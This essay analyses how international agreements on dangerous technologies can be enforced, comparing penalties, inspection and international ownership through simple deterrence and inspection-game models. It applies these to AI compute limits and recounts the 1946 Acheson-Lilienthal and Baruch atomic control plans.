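# Penalties versus inspection in the international control of dangerous technologies, from the atomic bomb to advanced AI

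## Punishment, inspection and joint management: three ways to enforce a limit

Since 1945, states have tried to limit several dangerous technologies by agreement, including nuclear weapons, long-range missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. In recent years, researchers have drafted similar limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under any such limit, a state that complies while its rival secretly cheats may end up worse off than if it had never signed. No world government exists to enforce the limit, so the parties have to agree among themselves on how to enforce it.

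Parties to an agreement can enforce a limit in three broad ways. A penalty-based design relies mainly on the other parties' threat to punish a violator. An inspection-based design relies mainly on finding violations early enough for the other parties to respond. Under managed development, which American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946, an international body owns or runs the dangerous activity, so any national program to do the same work is a visible violation.

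### One suspicion under each design

Uranium enrichment is a useful example. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a typical bomb. The same machines can enrich uranium for either use, so states that want to prevent bombs have reason to limit enrichment plants.

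Suppose a group of states agrees that each may run only one plant, at a declared address, with no more than 5,000 centrifuges. Some years later, satellite pictures show that one member has dug a large hall under a mountain and run a heavy power line to it. Its government says the hall is an ammunition store.

A penalty-based agreement specifies in advance what a member will lose if it cheats, such as its oil exports and its supply of foreign reactor fuel. The other parties monitor the member from outside with their own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, and impose the penalty if they conclude that the hall contains centrifuges. The penalty should work mainly as a deterrent before anyone digs, when the member's leaders weigh what they would gain against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Once the hall exists, the others face an awkward choice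 between ruining a country's economy on the evidence of some photographs and letting a possible violation pass.

Under an inspection-based agreement they would send a team on a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects. The inspectors would swab the walls for uranium particles, count any machines, and check the declared plant's uranium records against what is actually there. A refusal to let them in would also be informative, because nuclear inspectors and governments can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*).

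Inspection gives the other parties time to respond to a breakout, which is a rapid move, secret or open, from compliance to the forbidden capability. The response window is the time between the start of the breakout and the point at which a response can no longer undo the advantage. If a hidden plant needs twelve months to produce material for a bomb, and the other parties need six months to agree on a response and carry it out, then discovering the plant in month four leaves them enough time, but discovering it in month ten does not.

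Under managed development, an international authority would own the centrifuges and sell the fuel, and no member would have a national plant. Inspectors who found a national centrifuge hall under a mountain would not need to count the machines or measure the enrichment, because the hall itself would be a violation. The drawback is that the authority's plants have to stand on some country's territory, and a government that seized one would have a working enrichment plant on the first day of its breakout.

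### Rule, evidence, judgement, response

Enforcing an agreement takes at least four steps, and the agreement can fail at any of them.

Inspectors must be able to measure compliance with a limit, and the limit must also track the danger. The cap of 5,000 centrifuges is easy to measure, but 5,000 machines of a newer model may do several times the work of 5,000 old ones. Similarly, Baker and colleagues observe that a ceiling on the size of an AI training run may not capture harmful capability, which is what governments care about.

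Once evidence has been gathered, somebody has to judge it. This step deserves more attention than it gets, because real findings are often ambiguous. For unclear signs in AI, Baker and colleagues list increasingly burdensome steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt to the suspect computers, and partial penalties. It also matters who does the judging. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) recalls that the United States failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan in 1998 had been involved in weapons work. He adds that other governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it, because accepting it would commit them to punishing someone.

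Verification is the collection and judgement of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. The remaining step, enforcement, is whatever the other parties do once they judge that someone has broken it. In the nuclear field, different bodies do these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. When it finds apparent non-compliance, it refers the case to states, mainly through the United Nations Security Council.

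A penalty-based design focuses on the response to a violation, which the parties agree in advance. It provides little evidence of violations, and it makes judgement harder because a heavier penalty gives everyone a stronger reason to contest the finding. An inspection-based design improves the evidence and, if the inspectors are neutral, the judgement, but it leaves the response undecided. Managed development makes the rule precise enough that evidence and judgement become fairly simple, but it works no better than inspection against a government that breaks the rule openly and challenges the others to act.

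That last gap troubled Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he also expects the consequences to outweigh his gains. In a *Foreign Affairs* article a year later, which Roberts quotes at length, he added that even near-certain detection will not deter a state that believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". On this view, better inspection is necessary but may still fail to deter violations.

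In practice, treaties combine these designs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, depends on IAEA inspectors for evidence and on the Security Council for penalties. Some AI proposals would combine verification and enforcement in hardware. Baker and colleagues, for example, discuss tamper-proof chips that could not run a forbidden workload. A treaty is therefore described as penalty-based or inspection-based according to which method it relies on most.

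### Why a treaty differs from a criminal law

Criminologists' reasoning about penalties and detection helps up to a point in dealing with states that violate a limit. But unlike a burglar, a state may be able to reject a court's jurisdiction, vote on its own punishment, and do serious harm to the people who pay for that punishment.

The International Court of Justice in The Hague, the UN's main court, hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council, the one UN body that can order binding sanctions or authorise force. Five of the Council's fifteen members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) are permanent, and any one of them can veto a substantive decision. In 1986, Nicaragua won a case at the court over American support for armed rebels and took the judgment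 to the Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance.

Roberts notes that the three main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all have the UN Security Council as their last resort. Council action is a real threat to a small violator without a powerful ally, but a permanent member can veto any action against itself. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members, so neither could expect the Council to act against the other over a broken AI agreement.

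Punishment also has drawbacks for the punisher. Sanctions close a market to the sanctioning country's own exporters, and a military response risks war. Iklé wrote that states that want to deter violations must show they are ready to make a "double sacrifice" by accepting a heavier defence burden and the danger of a faster arms race. He expected injured governments to hold back, because by the time they had proof, they would have other policies involving the violator that seemed more promising than a quarrel over an accomplished fact. Distant states have even less reason to punish a violator. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's.

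Agreements still have some value. Between 1961 and 2001 the United States joined more than thirty arms control measures, and according to Roberts, many states complied with much of what they had signed. He thought Iklé's pessimism might become outdated if the major powers saw enough advantage in the treaties to act together against violators. That hope is more realistic when the violator is a small state than when it is one of the major powers.

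### The available responses

Without a court that can compel them, the injured parties still have several things they can do. From the mildest to the most dangerous, they are roughly these:

- They can expose the violation by publishing the evidence. This is cheap, and other governments will hardly join in anything stronger without it. Iklé expected little from exposure alone: "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short".
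- They can suspend the violator's rights under the agreement. The IAEA, for instance, may stop technical assistance, call for the return of material it has supplied, and suspend a member's privileges. This hurts only a state that values what it would lose.
- They can cut trade, either broadly or in the particular goods that the forbidden programme needs. Iklé thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the coalition behind them would be hard to hold together.
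- They can match the violation, building whatever they had agreed to give up. Iklé called this a restorative measure and saw its flaw as a deterrent. The cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does, or as he put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". A build-up that goes well beyond matching would deter more, at the price of the double sacrifice.
- They can withdraw. Many arms control treaties let a party leave after giving notice, three months in the case of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal frees the injured party, and it also frees the violator.
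- They can use force, which runs from covert sabotage and cyber attack to bombing and invasion. Against a state with nuclear weapons, few governments would choose this for anything short of a mortal threat.

Baker and colleagues give a similar list for AI, adding the loss of security guarantees and of shared AI benefits. They write that because such measures hurt both sides, the ideal is a threat that works without ever having to be carried out. But a rival may also see that carrying out the threat would hurt the side making it, and conclude that the threat is empty.

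### Why AI raises the question

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its output. The processing power needed for this is called compute, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Analysts measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs. They often express a stock of mixed chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power.

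An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand of them running for ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds) then give

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A single chip would take almost 2,500 years to do the same job. Doing it much faster requires thousands of chips, a building to house them, and megawatts of electricity.

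This physical trace explains why most proposals for limiting AI start with chips. Baker and colleagues compare chips with other things inspectors might count, but electricity has too many innocent uses, and algorithms and stored data take up hardly any space. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras in declared data centres with existing technology, if governments let them in.

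Chips resemble centrifuges up to a point, but research is much harder to see. A better training method can exist in a few people's heads, and once they use it the same result takes fewer chips, so a ceiling in FLOPs permits more capability every year. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, which could let clusters of about 5,000 chips together carry out a run that inspectors would expect to find in one huge building. Theft of a model is also harder to notice than theft of enriched uranium, because a thief can copy the weights, which are the product of the whole training run, and leave the original in place. For reasons like these, Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed cap on compute could hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while others prepare defences.

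Rivals may also have less time to respond. If AI systems come to do much of the research that produces their successors, a state that is a few months ahead might extend its lead and turn it into a military or cyber advantage before its rivals could react. Nobody has shown that this would happen, and because weights are easy to copy, a successful theft could close the gap overnight. But governments do not need to be certain that a lead would grow to distrust one-sided restraint. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

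The United States and China have no agreement in force that limits the development of advanced AI. They have agreed to hold a dialogue, which Berkowitz (2026) described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, no one has publicly explained so far how anyone would monitor compliance.

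## How large a penalty and how good an inspection deterrence needs

A government deciding whether to break an agreement would weigh four quantities: how much it would gain if it got away with the violation, how likely the other parties are to notice, how likely they are to punish it once they know, and how much it would lose if punished. Monitoring determines how likely they are to notice. Nobody can measure these four quantities reliably for a real government, but putting numbers on them shows which matter most and how far strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

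### The condition for compliance

Let G be the gain from an unpunished violation and L the loss from a punished one, both measured against what the state would have had by complying. Let p be the chance that the others detect the violation and r the chance that detection leads to punishment. The violator suffers the punishment with probability p × r and escapes it otherwise, so its expected gain is

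(1 − p × r) × G − p × r × L.

Complying is at least as good as cheating when this is zero or less, which means when

p × r ≥ G / (G + L).

Suppose a state's leaders would gain 10 from a violation and lose 30 if punished, in whatever unit they use. The threshold is then 10/40, or 0.25. If inspectors find half of all violations and the other governments punish 60 per cent of those detected, p × r is 0.30 and cheating loses the state 2 on average. If inspectors find 90 per cent of violations but the governments punish only one in five of those detected, p × r is 0.18. The state is not deterred, because cheating still gains it 2.8 on average. Even perfect detection would raise p × r only to 0.20, which illustrates Iklé's worry about what follows detection.

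Now suppose the leaders believe that the forbidden technology would give them lasting superiority over their rivals, so that G is 1,000 while L stays at 30. The threshold rises to 1,000/1,030, or about 0.97. Detection and punishment must both be nearly certain, and even a 98 per cent chance of each is not enough. If the product of the two probabilities stayed at 0.30, the penalty would have to exceed 2,300, almost eighty times as much as before. The calculation depends on what the leaders believe, whether or not the technology really is decisive, so a government that talks up the decisive advantage of advanced AI makes an agreement to limit it harder to enforce.

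The formula also assumes that punishment takes away the gain. A state that finishes its weapon before anyone notices may keep it, and then the penalty alone has to outweigh G. With G at 1,000, no penalty below 1,000 would deter such a state even if detection and punishment were certain. So p should count only detections within the response window. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections under this kind of time limit. In AI, the window might shrink as the technology advances.

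Early detection can help even when nobody punishes the violation. If the other parties learn of a breakout in time to build defences or catch up, the violator gains less. A fall in G from 1,000 to 20 would lower the threshold from 0.97 to 0.40, and no realistic increase in the penalty could lower it that far. This seems to be the best argument for an inspection-based design where the stakes are very high.

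Fear of the rival has the opposite effect. Suppose our original state, with a gain of 10, thinks there is an even chance that its rival is secretly cheating, and expects to lose 40 if it is unprepared for this. A secret programme of its own would then save it an expected loss of 20, so G rises to 30 and the threshold doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. Inspection that reassures the state about its rival can remove this extra incentive to cheat, although it may also expose military secrets.

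### Why rare, severe penalties look cheap

Because detection and punishment can partly substitute for each other, an enforcer might save money by catching few violators and punishing them very heavily. The economist Gary Becker worked out this argument for domestic crime in a 1968 article, reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds that of using the same time and resources in other ways. He then looked for the combination of detection and punishment that minimizes society's total loss, including the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the losses from the punishments themselves.

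Police and courts are expensive, while a legislature can lengthen sentences at almost no cost. If offenders are risk-neutral (they care only about the average outcome), halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves on enforcement. Repeating this trade pushes the chance of conviction towards zero and makes the punishment enormous. The argument is even stronger for offenders who dislike risk. In the notation above, deterring a state with a gain of 10 takes a penalty of 10 if half of all violations are punished, and a penalty of 990 if one in a hundred is.

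Becker saw several limits to this. He quoted a judge's view that "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment", and showed that this is to be expected if offenders like taking risks. Studies of seven kinds of felony in the United States also supported the judge's view. Becker added that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very severe, and that most punishments other than fines hurt people besides the offender. For instance, others have to pay for a prison's guards, buildings and food.

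These limits look much tighter when the offenders are states. A penalty of 990 may not be available. Other governments can cut off only the trade and aid they provide, so a state that trades little has little to lose. Sanctions and force also hurt the side that uses them, so they resemble prison more than a fine.

A heavier penalty may also make punishment less likely, much as it makes a jury less willing to convict. The state with a gain of 10, a loss of 30, a detection chance of 0.5 and a punishment chance of 0.6 complied because its combined chance of being detected and punished, 0.30, exceeded the threshold of 0.25. Tripling the loss to 90 lowers the threshold to 0.10. But if the heavier sanctions would hurt the other governments so much that they would impose them only one time in ten, the combined chance falls to 0.05 and the state cheats. The tripled penalty deters the state only if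 the chance of imposing it stays above 0.2.

Becker's reasoning also concerns averages over many offences. A city can tolerate some undetected burglaries if enforcement keeps the total low, but an agreement between two rivals over a decisive weapon may not survive a single undetected violation. In that case, the money saved on inspection is not worth the risk.

### When the inspector responds to the penalty

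So far the chance of detection has been fixed, but in reality inspectors decide how often to look, and they may look less often when they expect little cheating. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this overturns the usual view of penalties. In his model, a heavier penalty reduces the rate of enforcement but does not change the rate of violations.

Tsebelis compared someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on whether drivers obey the limit, because the police would rather do something else if nobody is speeding, but people don't change the chance of rain by staying at home. He called the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who began to fortify his house when a footprint showed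 him that someone else was on the island.

A small game between a state and an inspector shows how the result arises. Suppose a visit always uncovers a violation and punishment always follows, so r = 1. The state's payoffs are as before. A visit lowers the inspector's payoff by c = 2 but prevents the harm, D = 20, that an undetected violation would do.

| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
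|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, inspector −2 | State 0, inspector 0 |
| State violates | State −30, inspector −2 | State +10, inspector −20 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always visits, the state complies, and the visits become a waste of money. If the inspector then stops, the state violates, and visiting becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the inspector visits and the state violates at random, each with a particular probability.

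The inspector's rate must leave the state equally well off whether it cheats or complies. That rate is G/(G+L), or 25 per cent, at which cheating brings an expected 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. The state's rate of violation must make a visit worth exactly what it costs. That rate is c/D, or 10 per cent, at which a visit costs 2 and averts an expected harm of 0.10 × 20 = 2.

Raising the penalty from 30 to 90 lowers the inspector's rate to 10/100, or 10 per cent, but violations remain at 10 per cent because c and D have not changed. At first the heavier penalty would deter the state from cheating. The inspector would then find visits pointless and cut them back until cheating was just worth trying again. The inspector's average spending on visits falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the expected harm from undetected violations rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so the total stays at 2.

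Rewards for compliance do not reduce violations in Tsebelis's model either. If the other parties gave a complying state benefits worth 5, the inspection rate would fall to 12.5 per cent and violations would stay at 10 per cent. Cheaper inspection does reduce them. Halving the cost of a visit to 1 would halve the violation rate to 5 per cent, because inspecting would then be worthwhile even when cheating is rare.

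Other scholars have disputed the result. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), an exchange on Tsebelis's argument, William Bianco objected that the players in the model should meet repeatedly instead of once, and Peter Ordeshook thought that two players were too few and criticised technical errors. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016), which applies the model to tax evasion, calls the result misleading because the two sides' payoffs are not independent. Tsebelis's *Penalty and Crime* (1993) answered some of the criticism with two further models, in which the players know less about each other or have more options, and reached the same conclusion.

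Bianco's objection seems the most relevant to treaties. The parties deal with each other for years, so a state caught in a violation today can lose future cooperation, and an inspector can earn a reputation for turning up. A violation rate of 10 per cent is also hard to interpret when one government is deciding once whether to dig a secret hall. It is probably best read as meaning that the inspector should put the chance of cheating at about one in ten. Even so, the danger in the model is real, because governments that pay for inspection can decide they need less of it when the penalty is severe.

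### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

The result changes if the inspector can promise to keep inspecting. Mathematicians began to study inspection games in the 1960s with arms control in mind. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector announce a rate of random inspection before the other side acts. The inspected state has no matching move, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break that promise.

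If the inspector in our example commits to visiting 26 per cent of the time, the state can expect 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 30 = −0.4 from cheating, so it complies. The inspector's total cost falls from 2 without the commitment to 0.52, all of it for visits, since there are no violations. The visits are hardly more frequent than before, but the state now knows that the inspector will not relax when compliance improves.

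At an inspection rate of exactly 25 per cent, the state would be indifferent between cheating and complying. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains why the result still holds. If the state cheated at that rate, the inspector could prevent it by promising a very slightly higher one.

Commitment also lets a severe penalty make up for a low chance of detection again, as Becker proposed. With a loss of 90, visits 11 per cent of the time are enough to make cheating unprofitable, and they reduce the inspector's payoff by only 0.22. This works provided that the inspector keeps to the promised rate and the others do impose the penalty.

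Keeping to the inspection rate may be difficult, because once every state complies, each visit costs money and finds nothing, and someone will propose cutting the budget. Von Stengel notes that the inspector must be able to commit to inspecting, since otherwise it would have no reason to inspect a state that complies. He suggests that a treaty could fix the frequency of inspections and use a public random device, such as a "roulette wheel", to decide when they happen, with odds that the inspected state can verify.

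A rate of inspection works better than a fixed number of visits. Von Stengel mainly studied inspectors who have a fixed number of visits to spread over a longer period, facing a state that can count them. Suppose a treaty allows one surprise visit in four years, and punishment again costs three times what a successful violation brings. The inspector's best plan puts the visit in each of the first three years with probability 1/7 and in the fourth with probability 4/7. The state complies until the visit has taken place, then cheats safely. Since the visit falls in one of the first three years with probability 3/7, the treaty fails about 43 per cent of the time, even with a committed inspector. A separate draw each year with a 26 per cent chance of a visit would need about the same number of visits on average, and would never leave the state with a year that it knew to be safe.

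Inspectors already do some of this. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) finds that the idea of an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it applies naturally to inspections. According to *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), inspectors in various international safeguards systems tell the inspected party in advance what procedure they will follow. The party then knows how the inspectors will decide whether to raise an alarm, but not what their measurements will show.

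### What false alarms do to a penalty

Real inspectors sometimes accuse innocent states. A swab may pick up uranium that arrived on second-hand equipment, or a measuring error may look like missing material. Even a fairly low rate of such mistakes can produce more false alarms than true ones, because most states comply most of the time.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 inspections are of violating states and 980 are of complying ones. If inspectors detect 80 per cent of the violations and wrongly raise an alarm in 5 per cent of the other inspections, they will raise 16 true alarms and 49 false ones. Only about one in four of the 65 alarms will be true.

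Successful deterrence makes this worse. If only 2 states in 1,000 were cheating, the same inspectors would raise about 50 false alarms and fewer than 2 true ones, so roughly 3 per cent of alarms would be correct. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the mathematics of verification, notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases, and that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms.

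Governments that understand these odds will hesitate to punish anyone on the basis of an alarm alone. If inspectors detect four violations in five but governments act on only one alarm in four, the chance that a violation is punished is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20. That is below the threshold of 0.25 for the state with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, so the state is not deterred, because the inspectors' errors have made a response too unlikely.

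A follow-up inspection can remove most of the false alarms. If a second team has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, it will confirm about 13 true alarms and 2 or 3 false ones out of the original 65. Roughly 84 per cent of the confirmed alarms are then correct, which gives governments much better grounds to act. Overall detection drops from 80 to 64 per cent, but if governments punish four confirmed violations in five, the probability that a violation is punished is about 0.51 and the state complies. The gain is smaller if both teams can make the same mistake, for example by swabbing the same contaminated machine. The second visit also takes time, which may be a problem if the response window is short.

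An agreement could instead make the penalty automatic, so that nobody has the chance to hesitate. Complying states would then bear the cost of the inspectors' mistakes. Avenhaus and Okada include this cost in the condition for compliance. If α is the chance of a false alarm and F is what one costs the accused, a state with r = 1 complies when

p ≥ (G + α × F) / (G + L).

False alarms give a state less reason to comply, because it may be punished anyway, so deterrence requires a higher chance of detection. The increase is modest in our example. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the same penalty of 30 for compliant states and violators, the required chance of detection rises from 0.25 to about 0.29.

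The effect on a state's willingness to join could be much larger. If inspections have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest state expects to lose 1.5 at each inspection when the automatic penalty is 30, and 4.5 when it is 90. If membership brings it benefits worth 3 between inspections, it would gain by joining under the lighter penalty but do better to stay out under the heavier one. If inspectors cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, its expected loss under the heavier penalty would fall to 0.9, and it would gain by joining.

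## The atomic control plans of 1946

Governments first had to choose between these designs when they tried to control the atomic bomb. In November 1945, three months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the weapon and called for international control. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up the next month. The commission was to propose how to remove atomic weapons from national arsenals, with safeguards to protect complying states against cheating.

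### Why the planners gave up on inspection alone

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The other four were Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three business executives. After about seven weeks, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

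The consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but they unanimously concluded that inspection could not provide security if governments ran their own atomic plants and merely promised not to make bombs.

Their first reason was technical. Atomic power and atomic bombs require mostly the same materials and plants. A reactor that burns natural uranium for power also turns some of it into plutonium, a second bomb material. An inspector at a national reactor would therefore have to work out what the government meant to do with the plutonium. Inspectors would also have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon, because the consultants thought outside checks at any single stage were too unreliable.

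The consultants cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to cover one diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. The inspectors would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this at least as obnoxious as anyone else would.

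The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also questioned whether good scientists would want to be inspectors. Inspectors would need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, in a fast-changing field, because they could not search for a type of factory they had never heard of. But work that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith would attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition enforcement squads.

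The argument the consultants considered decisive was that countries building up their own atomic industries would become rivals and suspect one another, and that this suspicion would itself be a reason to start a secret programme. In the previous section, fear of a cheating rival tripled a state's gain from cheating. The consultants thought inspection would increase this suspicion, since every check would imply doubt about the host's good faith.

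The consultants were too pessimistic about inspection in general, since the IAEA has inspected nationally owned plants for decades. But they were thinking about great powers in an arms race, and the IAEA has never had to hold the United States or Russia to a promise not to build bombs.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. The Authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that can be turned into bomb material once some uranium is available. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and keep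 the stockpiles. It would also have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives, because otherwise it might not recognise a new route to a bomb.

National governments and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually generate power in reactors whose fuel the Authority had "denatured", or treated so that it would not work in a bomb without difficult further processing. The consultants estimated that a country diverting the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. About half of all atomic power would have to come from the Authority's own plants, which would make the fuel for the others.

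Denaturing was a weak point. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, public questions about denaturing led General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, to convene leading scientists to assess how much safety it offered. By June the American delegate at the UN was telling other governments that the public seemed to have overestimated its value. If denatured fuel was easier to use in a bomb than the consultants believed, some of the activities they had left under national control should have been classed as dangerous.

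The main benefit of international ownership was that violations would be easier to recognize, as with the centrifuge hall under the mountain. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a "red light", whatever its owner said about it. Inspectors would also raise fewer false alarms, because they would no longer have to distinguish lawful reactors from misused ones.

The Authority would still have to find hidden mines. Its geologists would survey the world for uranium and could return to any region when new knowledge made that worthwhile. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government to admit inspectors. This was an early and rather slow form of challenge inspection, and the consultants admitted that it left many questions unanswered. They relied more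 on their belief that no government could hide a secret programme large enough to be a threat, because it would need so many unusual installations, from the mine to the bomb.

### Warning time instead of punishment

The Authority's plants had to stand on some country's territory, and the consultants did not think the Authority could defend them. A UN guard would be little more than a token against the host country's army. The consultants instead proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, under a plan written into the Authority's charter, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs.

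Spreading the plants among countries would shorten the time that any one country had the bomb alone. As a rough example, suppose a government seizes the plants on its territory and needs twelve months to make a bomb, and its rivals take two months to decide to do the same. They will have bombs in month fourteen, so the first country will be the only one with the bomb for two months. If all the plants were in the first country and its rivals needed five years to build their own, it would be the only one with the bomb for more than four years.

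Spreading the plants brought every host country closer to a bomb. A country that would have needed several years to build one from scratch might need only one year after seizing a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants wanted to reduce this danger by designing plants that were hard to misuse and by keeping stocks of bomb material small. Even so, they were accepting less time to respond to a violation in return for a smaller advantage to the violator.

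The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not propose any punishment for a seizure. It required that danger signals come early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to take appropriate action, and left governments to decide what that action should be. The plan therefore left open what should follow detection, a question Iklé would ask fifteen years later.

The United States would be well placed if the plan failed early. The Americans would hand over their plants and knowledge in stages, beginning with the control of raw materials, and could keep making bombs until some later stage. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the plants would still be on American soil.

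### Baruch's penalties and the quarrel over them

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American plan at the UN. On 5 April Oppenheimer went to Baruch's home to discuss the report. John Hancock, a member of Baruch's team, recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer had great faith that the American people would act quickly if another country broke the agreement. Hancock was less sure. He noted that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, but the other powers had not prepared, and he called this "the crux of the issue before us".

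Baruch's solution was to put the response in the treaty. When he presented the plan on 14 June, he kept the Authority and most of its functions, though he spoke of "managerial control or ownership" where the consultants had wanted ownership. He then called for "condign" punishment, meaning punishment that fits the crime, and for penalties as immediate and certain as governments could make them. The text of the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) lists five offences:

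- having or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- having or separating material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or that it had licensed;
- deliberately interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms.

Under Baruch's plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch said that this exception to the veto applied only to atomic energy. He also suggested that courts might punish individuals, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

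He gave several reasons. Governments had renounced weapons before without any means of enforcing the promise, and he thought nobody would trust another one. A country that gave up a "winning" weapon would need a guarantee of safety. Above all, there would be little time. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and "the bomb does not wait upon debate". He did not say what the penalties should be, only that they should be as serious as the nations might wish.

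Acheson thought that Baruch's emphasis on enforcement was a mistake. He explained why on 2 November in a three-hour talk with John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the General Assembly, who recorded it in *Memorandum of Conversation*. No sanction was automatic, Acheson said, because there was no marshal or sheriff to impose it on a state. Americans worried that the Soviet Union would violate the treaty, and if it did, the world would split into two blocs of roughly equal power. Enforcement would then mean war, with or without a treaty. He dismissed enforcement as "paper talk" and said that Baruch, by emphasising it, had created an insoluble problem for the United States.

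Baruch wanted to raise both the penalty for violations and the chance that governments would impose it. Acheson replied that no treaty clause could do much to raise that chance when the punishment was a war between great powers. He accepted that some enforcement system was necessary but warned against relying on it too heavily. He thought ordinary inspection was no better, since it would not reveal a weapons programme until the final stages, when there was too little time to respond. Like the consultants, he wanted foreigners inside the plants as operators, who would notice misuse as they worked.

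The report Lilienthal had signed as chairman already contained an argument against leading with punishment. The consultants wanted a plan that was not "wholly negative, suppressive, and police-like", because they thought only constructive work would attract the people the plan needed. Oppenheimer's objection was more tactical. He had told Baruch's team in April that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet system as it stood, and that the United States should make an honourable offer and find out whether the Soviet Union was willing to cooperate. The veto clause made that test harder to interpret, because the Soviet Union could reject the clause without revealing what it thought of the Authority.

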